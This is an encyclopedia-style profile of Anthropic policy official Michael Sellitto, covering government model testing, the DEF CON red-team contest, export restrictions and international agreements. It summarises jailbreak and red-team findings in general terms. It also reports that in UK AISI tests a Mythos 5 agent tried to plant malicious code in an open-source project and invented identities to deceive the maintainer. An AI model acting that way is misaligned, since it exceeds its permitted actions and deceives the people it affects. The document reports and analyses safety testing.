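# Michael Sellitto and Anthropic's policy work with governments

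## Career: the State Department, the White House, Stanford and Anthropic

Michael Sellitto is a former State Department and White House official who works on policy at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. He joined from Stanford University by August 2022 and has since led much of the company's work with governments. In 2026 his title was Head of International Policy. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers founded to work together on safety, and is an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

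He seldom speaks at length in public, and almost never in a personal capacity. Anthropic decides which outsiders may examine its models before release, signs agreements with foreign governments, and lobbies over laws that would bind it. He handles these relations, so his remarks can show what the company is prepared to do, even when they reveal little about him.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers testing a chatbot often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share information about flaws, and the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model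 before its public release. Government bodies that do this include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which until 2025 were called the AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, respectively.

Cooperation with such bodies can rest on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, usually without legal force. Export controls, by contrast, are legally binding government limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic has been subject to them. Dastin reported for Reuters in August 2026, in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, that the Trump administration temporarily stopped the company from selling its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreigners.

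Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI development proceeds, by agreement or by law. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level come into being in a given country or worldwide.

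### Diplomacy and cybersecurity

Sellitto earned a bachelor's degree from New York University's Stern School of Business and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the CNAS biography *Michael Sellitto*. At the State Department he worked in the Bureau of Counterterrorism and as Special Assistant to William Burns and then Antony Blinken, who each served as Deputy Secretary of State, the department's second-ranking post. Burns left the post in late 2014 and Blinken took it up in early 2015. Sellitto advised both men on politics, energy, security and trade in South and Central Asia, and on cyber policy and counterterrorism worldwide.

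In 2015 he moved to the White House as Director for Cybersecurity Policy on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy among the departments. He stayed until 2018, working under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. According to an OECD profile from his Stanford years, *Michael Sellitto*, he led international engagement on cybersecurity, negotiated partnerships with other countries, promoted "a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace" abroad, and worked on the digital economy and internet governance.

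That phrase refers to a specific American policy. States were by then routinely breaking into one another's networks and disagreed about what rules should apply. Russia and China had proposed an international code of conduct. The United States preferred to build on existing law, and the State Department set out how in its International Cyberspace Policy Strategy of March 2016.

International law was the basis. In 2013 a group of government experts set up by the UN General Assembly agreed that existing law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. Under the US interpretation, a cyberattack with effects like a bomb's could therefore count as a use of force.

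Most intrusions fall well short of that. For these, the framework relied on peacetime norms, which are voluntary rules of conduct for states. A second UN experts' report, in 2015, listed eleven. For instance, a state should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure, harm that state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for wrongful acts online. The United States also wanted a norm that was not on the list, against stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage. Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on this in September 2015, and the G20 leaders endorsed the principle two months later.

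The framework's remaining element, confidence-building measures, came from Cold War arms control. Governments exchange contact points, warnings and information about their policies, so that nobody mistakes an accident or a criminal's work for an attack by a state. The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States and Russia, adopted a first set for cyberspace in 2013 and expanded it in 2016.

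A state that broke one of the norms faced no penalty except what other states chose to impose. Promoting the norms abroad therefore mattered, because a voluntary norm is effective only if many governments endorse it and object when a state breaks it. The results in Sellitto's years were mixed. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the 2015 report, but the next group of experts failed to reach agreement in June 2017, largely because its members disputed how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyberspace. Sellitto's biographies don't name any country he negotiated with or any text he worked on, so his part in these events is unknown.

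### Stanford

Sellitto then went to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which opened in 2019 under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. He was its first staff member and its founding deputy director. CNAS calls him "instrumental" in the institute's strategic plans and in its reputation among policymakers, but such praise is common in professional biographies, and CNAS doesn't tie it to a particular project. When Stanford HAI (2023) gave the same title to Russell Wald, its policy chief, it described the job as overseeing research, education, policy, corporate programmes and administration. If the job was similar in Sellitto's time, he was running an institute, and policy was only part of his work.

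HAI's main cause in Washington in those years was a national research cloud. RegLab, a Stanford research group, dates Li and Etchemendy's first call for one to late 2019. In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), they argued at more length that advanced AI research needs computing power and large datasets, and that university researchers were short of both. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. Li and Etchemendy wanted a federal task force to plan a system that would give academics affordable computing, secure access to government data and expert help. The institute had recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities for a joint letter to the President and Congress, but held it back when the pandemic began.

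The campaign still succeeded. Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in December 2020, as Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) recounts, and it became law in January as part of the annual defence bill. The institute then organised a course at Stanford Law School in which students worked out how such a cloud might run. The resulting white paper, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), recommended that the government begin by subsidising time on commercial clouds, because it could do this quickly and researchers already knew the software. Meanwhile, the government should pilot a publicly owned system, because owning the hardware costs less when demand is close to continuous. Access would go first to faculty who lead research at American colleges and universities, and to agencies willing to contribute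 valuable data.

HAI's supporters included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing and might have gained from the first track. Ho and colleagues disclosed the support and said no donor had any part in the research.

As a deputy director, Sellitto may well have had a hand in a campaign of this size, but nobody has described his role in print. His name appears twice in the white paper, once among the people thanked for help in preparing it and once in the list of participants at a feedback workshop on 5 August 2021. According to its disclosures, Wald built the coalition behind the Act and lobbied Congress to pass it. Stanford HAI credits the law professor Daniel Ho with research that pushed the idea "from concept to a proposal before Congress". The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the research resource itself, was introduced in July 2023, when Sellitto was already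 at Anthropic.

Stanford HAI's *Policy* describes the institute's programmes for policymakers: a three-day boot camp each August for senior congressional staff from both parties and both chambers, a training series for federal employees, and a free online course for public servants anywhere. The institute says Wald created the boot camp. It is unclear which of the programmes, if any, began under Sellitto, and his biographies don't credit him with any of them.

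Sellitto is credited on the AI Index, HAI's yearly compilation of data on the field. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists him as a member of the steering committee and one of thirteen authors. Its policy chapter covers national AI strategies, cooperation between governments, American public investment and legislative activity, subjects close to his later work for Anthropic. Two other committee members have also worked at the company: Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-directed the Index, and Deep Ganguli, HAI's founding research director, who started Anthropic's team on the societal effects of AI. Sellitto therefore knew people at Anthropic before he moved there, though neither is reported to have recruited him.

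### Anthropic

Sellitto moved from HAI to Anthropic sometime between August 2021 and August 2022. The white paper's workshop list still lists him at HAI in August 2021. On 22 August 2022, CNAS (2022) welcomed him as an adjunct senior fellow in its Technology and National Security Program and gave his post as Anthropic's Head of Geopolitics and Security Policy. He was therefore at the company some months before ChatGPT came out that November and AI became a daily concern for governments.

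SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a speaker's biography for the Singapore Conference on AI that December, shortens his title to Head of Geopolitics and Security and describes his job as studying how AI affects competition between nations, their relations and their security. By 11 November 2024 he was Head of Global Affairs, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto*, which lists him on a panel about voluntary corporate commitments. CNAS still uses that title, but the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, for an appearance in 2026, calls him Head of International Policy. Anthropic does not seem to have announced any of these changes, and the biographies show only the dates by which he held each title.

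On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. According to the announcement, he will lead its work on policy, strategic international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and, until July, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also served since January on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and he gave up that seat to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Dastin wrote that the appointment came amid a bad year with Washington, in which the Pentagon had blacklisted the company's technology after a dispute over military uses and Anthropic had gone to court over it.

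The evidence does not suggest that Sellitto was demoted, although Cuéllar's title resembles Sellitto's former one. Neither the announcement nor the Reuters report mentions Sellitto, Cuéllar's post is new and more senior, and nobody has given a reason for Sellitto's change of title. Cuéllar's brief now includes international work, but it is not public whether Sellitto reports to him directly.

Others at Anthropic also work with foreign governments. Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role* reports that Jeffrey Bleich, until then the company's top lawyer, became an international special envoy, and Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* describes his new work as coordinating with governments abroad. An Anthropic statement on foreign policy may therefore come from any of several people, and Sellitto should get credit or blame only for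 those that carry his name.

### The public record

Sellitto's public remarks are few, mostly short quotations in press reports and appearances on conference panels. He is not known to have testified to Congress, where colleagues have spoken for the company. His OECD profile lists eight publications, all of them the 2021 AI Index or chapters of it. CNAS credits him with three items, but two have the titles of news stories about hackers attacking AI models at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. The third, "Pacing AI without Washington", is labelled as a news briefing, and the title alone is not enough to tell whether he favours pacing, or on what terms.

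Sellitto's biographies repeat one another nearly word for word, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Milken Institute says that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not check them. For ordinary purposes, the biographies are still reliable enough on his posts and dates, since a false claim to have served on the National Security Council staff would be easy to expose. For claims about his influence, they amount to a single source, probably Sellitto himself or his employer.

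His personal views are harder to determine because he has nearly always spoken for an institution. At the White House he promoted a framework that was government policy, as any official in the post would have done. The AI Index had thirteen authors. Since he joined Anthropic, his company title has appeared with his name, even at CNAS, where he holds a fellowship while still employed by Anthropic. A quotation from him is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to say publicly at the time. It is evidence of his own opinion when he says it is, or when he departs from the company's published position.

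## Testing by hackers and government institutes

Sellitto's best-documented remarks are about letting outsiders test AI models, and most date from August 2023. That month Anthropic entered a model in a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker convention, and he spoke to the press about it for the company.

### The DEF CON contest

The AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI since 2018, ran the Generative Red Team Challenge with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House supported the contest and helped design it. Entrants had 50 minutes each at one of 156 terminals on a closed network, according to Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023). They drew a model at random, without learning which company had made it, and chose from a list of 21 challenges. One was to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number. Others were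 to make it get arithmetic wrong, invent an American law, or assert that some groups of people are worth less than others. Entrants who thought an attempt had worked submitted the conversation for grading, and successes earned points on a leaderboard.

The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with the first results, reports 2,244 participants and 164,208 messages in two and a half days. The message count includes the models' replies, so people typed about half of the messages. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions.

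Sellitto's main argument for taking part was that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," as he said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. He added that Anthropic had a large evaluation team but still needed people with different backgrounds to try things from other angles. He told Axios that because the most advanced models cost so much to build, knowledge of them was "locked up within a small number of well-funded private companies".

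Two of the entrants' findings support his view that different backgrounds are valuable, since an evaluation team in San Francisco could easily have missed them. Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a politician from Oklahoma's early years. The answer was flattering and left out Murray's part in passing Jim Crow laws. A German doctoral student found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

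The argument for using many testers is weaker. According to ITPro Today, the organisers' 2024 report found that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. Government specialists who attacked a later Anthropic model routinely got past its safeguards. The models and methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a crowd of people with 50 minutes each is better at finding everyday errors than at judging how well safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.

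The companies also limited what the public could learn. CyberScoop reported that it took the White House's involvement to get them to participate, and Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, said the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like". Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, and corporate partners reviewed the text in advance. The authors nonetheless describe their analysis as independent, in a passage reproduced by OODA Loop. There is no public information about which of the constraints, if any, Anthropic wanted.

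### What the contest took from computer security

Red-teaming was a long-established practice in cybersecurity. The points and leaderboard came from capture-the-flag, a game played at security conferences in which hackers compete to break into practice systems. The organisers also held back the results at first, as security researchers commonly do when they find a hole in a product, so that nobody could exploit the flaws before the companies had fixed them.

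Sellitto knew from his White House years how officials regarded hacker conferences. He told Chatterjee for *Hackers in Vegas take on AI* (2023) that DEF CON and its sister conference Black Hat had once been fairly fringe and "maybe even frowned upon by law enforcement types", but that governments now took part "in a really significant way". That weekend, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, spent an hour trying the challenges herself.

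The borrowed methods did not fit perfectly, because the contest's judges could not always agree on what counted as a failure. With ordinary software, a hacker either gets in or doesn't. One entrant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the usefulness of medicine. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it ranked people by worth, since who gets to be a doctor is not random.

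Flaws in language models are also harder to repair, because a programmer can often trace a conventional flaw to a few lines of code, while a model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text. "This is computer security 30 years ago," Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. "We're just breaking stuff left and right." He expected the contestants to find new, hard problems rather than fixes.

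Sellitto conceded part of this in a press briefing, where he said that understanding the models' capabilities and safety issues "is sort of an open area of scientific inquiry". It was a candid thing for a company to say about a product already on sale. It was also a reason for more testing, though it left open what standard a model should have to meet.

The next year's contest was closer to a professional evaluation. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, described it as "less flashy and more procedural" and as an attempt to simulate realistic testing conditions. CSET still found no consensus on how to do red-teaming.

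### The agreement with the US institute

By then governments had begun testing models themselves. Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, Alder reported for FedScoop. On 29 August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms.

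The company gives the institute access to major new models before their public release. Government staff then test what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. The institute, working with its British counterpart, suggests safety improvements to the company. The institute keeps its access after release, and the two sides do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The company therefore gets expert criticism while it can still make changes, and the government learns early what new models can do.

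In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Testers had looked for ways around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

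Jack Clark spoke for Anthropic when the memorandum was signed. That November, Sellitto argued to FedScoop that knowledge of national security risks is held largely within government, which his years in government put him in a good position to judge.

The argument is most convincing for weapons. A company that isn't allowed to know which details of a weapon's design are secret cannot reliably tell whether its chatbot has given one away. The government has less of an advantage in finding jailbreaks. By the summer of 2023, academics at Carnegie Mellon had found an automated way past the defences of leading chatbots without needing classified information.

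### The first joint evaluation

In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November.

The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. In some tests the model answered questions, and another model usually graded its answers. In others it worked as an agent, with software tools and a limited number of steps to finish a task. Scientists also probed it by hand, and machine learning experts tried to jailbreak it. The testers compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

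| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

The US cyber scores differ by one challenge, 13 solved against 14, and NIST warns that small gaps may fall within the margin of error. In the British cyber tests, the model also completed 90% of the tasks rated as within reach of a technical non-expert, according to the full technical report. It completed about a third of the apprentice-level tasks.

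In biology, the model did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and in most instances significantly worse than human experts. The US institute then gave it bioinformatics tools, software for analysing biological data such as DNA sequences. Its scores rose with these tools and sometimes exceeded the experts'.

The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The British institute, which also used jailbreaks of its own, found that it could "routinely" get past them. Both said their results were in line with earlier research on other AI systems.

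The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, put the biology and safeguard results together and called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". That somewhat overstates the evidence. The biology test was a pilot that measured help with research tasks, and making a weapon takes far more than beating experts on some of them. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and said the safeguard tests could not determine how risky the model was.

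The evaluation supports Sellitto's argument less than one might expect, because much of the published testing needed no secret knowledge. The US institute used public cyber challenges and tried public jailbreaks. The British institute built 32 of its 47 cyber challenges privately, but it withheld all its biology findings, so outsiders cannot check whether government expertise made the greatest difference in biology.

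Those scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. The knowledge that Sellitto said was inside government is more relevant now than when he made the argument.

### From safety to security

In his argument, Sellitto explains why a company should want government testers, but he doesn't address which government they should work for or what officials may do with what they learn. Both questions have come into dispute since 2025.

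Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reported in February that Britain had renamed its institute and made a new agreement with Anthropic. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security, but security was still central to CAISI's work. It was to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology. This narrower purpose suits Sellitto's argument quite well, since he had defended government testing on national security grounds. It was less welcome to people who wanted CAISI to look at bias or other social harms.

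The testing continued and expanded. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The administration, which had come to office promising to speed up AI, was now considering whether to require clearance for new models.

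### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of a model's pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and biology.

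In its launch announcement, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to others at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The announcement covered who could use the model, but did not explain why a government tester with a long record of access should have to wait along with the customers. Ticong notes that UK AISI had been allowed to test the earlier Mythos 5 although that model was also restricted to American organisations at the time.

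A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until US officials had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's reason, "Because they're American companies," and the official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the month. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Either the policy was newer than the official claimed or officials applied it unevenly. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and Sellitto is not known to have spoken about it.

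British officials feared what they called a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a worry that only the US government would review frontier models. The model did have other outside testers, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. But an additional tester can find more problems, as UK AISI had just shown. Its cyber tests of recent models recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Ticong reports. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards, so customers would not normally use the model under these conditions. Still, Anthropic tightened its containment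 and monitoring afterwards. UK AISI can also find such problems after a release, but by then the model is in use.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described it as the second model in a month that the company had kept from the institute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed this to him.

### If a tester objects

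Critics of voluntary testing say that it leaves out the most important step. A memorandum can provide for access and feedback, but NIST's 2024 announcement did not say what would happen if the institute thought a model too dangerous to release. In one mild example, Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet knowing that testers had got past its safeguards. There is no sign that either institute asked the company to wait, and they may have seen no reason to, given the model's modest abilities. But the published terms did not oblige Anthropic to wait if asked.

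In June 2026 the US government showed that it could act without such a clause. It restricted exports of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first of its kind before a launch. In July Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies might use new models from both developers. An American objection can therefore have serious consequences, but a company cannot look up beforehand what would trigger one. In August officials met technology executives to finalise a security review for closed models, which their developers control tightly. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the government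 would enforce the review or whether it would publish the details. In September organisations from the left and the right asked for the review's release in a joint letter.

Britain has no comparable power over American developers. UK AISI tests their models with their permission, and in September they apparently stopped allowing it because Washington asked them to.

The administration withdrew that request in October. Developers can again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of the Telegraph's report. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Access is still voluntary, and he would not promise that it would last. He said that a country that relies on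 someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

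## Agreements with other governments and international coordination

Anthropic's dealings with the Australian government over their agreement are well documented because the Australian Treasury (2026) released its papers under freedom of information law. The papers include two emails from Sellitto, among the few published texts in his own words.

### A meeting in Canberra

On 17 March 2026 Sellitto wrote to ask Jim Chalmers, Australia's Treasurer, to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the afternoon of 1 April. A colleague later arranged the time. Anthropic was about to open an office in Sydney, and Sellitto wrote that the company looked forward to working with the government on "AI safety, national security, and diffusion in line with Australian values". Diffusion here means the spread of AI through the economy. Anthropic was also "exploring opportunities for compute", meaning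 data centre capacity. Sellitto signed as Head of Global Affairs, so he probably became Head of International Policy later in the year.

Treasury officials cleared a brief for Chalmers on 30 March. Its profile of Sellitto follows the CNAS biography almost point for point and misspells his name once. The brief is more informative about what the government wanted from the meeting, covering copyright, data centres and the memorandum ministers were then negotiating with Anthropic.

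Copyright was the hardest subject. A developer that trains a model in Australia generally needs permission from the owners of any protected material it uses, and in October 2025 the government ruled out an exception for text and data mining. Officials advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders. They noted that the company had made no submissions on copyright to the department responsible. An Australian Financial Review article attached to the brief described the issue as an impasse that stood in the way of Anthropic building data centres in the country. Sellitto's email, a short request for a meeting, didn't mention copyright.

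Data centre developers complained of slow environmental and planning approvals. The government was working with the states to speed these up, but it had also just published expectations that developers deal in good faith with local communities, avoid straining energy and water supplies, and create work for Australians.

### The memorandum of 1 April

Amodei and Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed the memorandum on the day of the planned meeting. According to the Treasury brief, it would be the first arrangement with a company under the National AI Plan, which Australia released in December 2025.

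The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published covers safety only in general terms. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies that include Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks. It mentions neither joint evaluations nor unreleased models. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to share its findings on model capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It compared this with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, and mentioned early access to models as one of their benefits. This hints that Australia's institute will also see models early, but Anthropic did not promise it.

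The economic provisions are more concrete. Anthropic will share data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, to help the government follow AI's effects on work. The first sectors are natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The data cover only one company's product, but few governments have better data. Anthropic also agreed to follow the data centre expectations in its Australian operations, and announced partnerships with four research institutions worth AUD$3 million in Claude credits.

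The government gave up very little in return. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and commits neither side to any later arrangement. It does not mention copyright, though it includes a general commitment by Anthropic to uphold Australian law. Treasury officials described it as an umbrella for more detailed agreements, and its value will depend on whether those follow.

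Sellitto requested the meeting and joined the delegation. The papers name the ministers who negotiated for Australia, but not the people who negotiated for Anthropic.

There seems to be no record of what Sellitto said at the Singapore Conference on AI in 2023 or at the Paris Peace Forum in 2024.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten weeks after the signing in Canberra, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. This showed how little an agreement like the one signed in Canberra could guarantee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users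 were American.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would essentially stop new frontier releases. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. This account comes from a company defending its main product, but its complaint about the lack of a clear procedure doesn't depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

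The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June officials let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

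The interruption caused practical problems for allies. The Jerusalem Post reported that organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems, and that some of them ran hospitals or supplied power or water. The European Union had received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Chatham House argued that shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes also weakened the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared emergency.

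Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for other suppliers. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) expected the embargo to do similar damage and recalled that some of the distrust from 2013 had outlasted the Obama administration's reforms. He quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, who called the embargo "another wake-up call" for Europe. He also counted some 46 countries with public money in about 135 national AI projects. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the figure is better evidence of an existing wish for independence than of the embargo's effect.

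Allies' actions were milder than their statements. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the restrictions were still in force. After the order was lifted, the European Commission said it wanted to step up its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit if governments sought alternatives to American technology, but his description fits what the Europeans did.

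The order made no exception for countries that had agreements with Anthropic. A government with such an agreement can still lose access because of a decision in Washington, as Britain found again in September in the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

### What company leaders asked of the G7

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, in France, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a plan to get round the restrictions. It would give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models.

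Two days later the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, this was only the second time the group's leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session. The first was with internet companies in 2011.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, people with knowledge of the talks told CNBC. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on trade in chips and components that excluded China, and on the risks of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and assess models' capabilities impartially. Mark Carney, Canada's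 prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment.

Amodei asked for American leadership five days after Washington had forced him to withdraw his best products. His request was consistent with Anthropic's objection, which was to how the government used its power. Agreed rules on access might also have spared allies a sudden cutoff. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The request also fitted Anthropic's earlier position. After the Paris AI summit of 2025, the company had said that the next summit should concentrate on keeping democracies ahead, on the risks of AI and on its economic effects.

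Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) criticises the proposal for mainly solving the companies' own problem, which is that countries regulate AI differently. It recommends that the G7 accept the offer but bring governments and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, is a precedent. Its standards are effective because a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted in financial markets.

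### Proposals to slow down

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, addressed the speed of AI development, which common testing standards would not by themselves slow. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter's first signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. A week later more than 1,300 people had signed, according to a congressman's statement backing the letter, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

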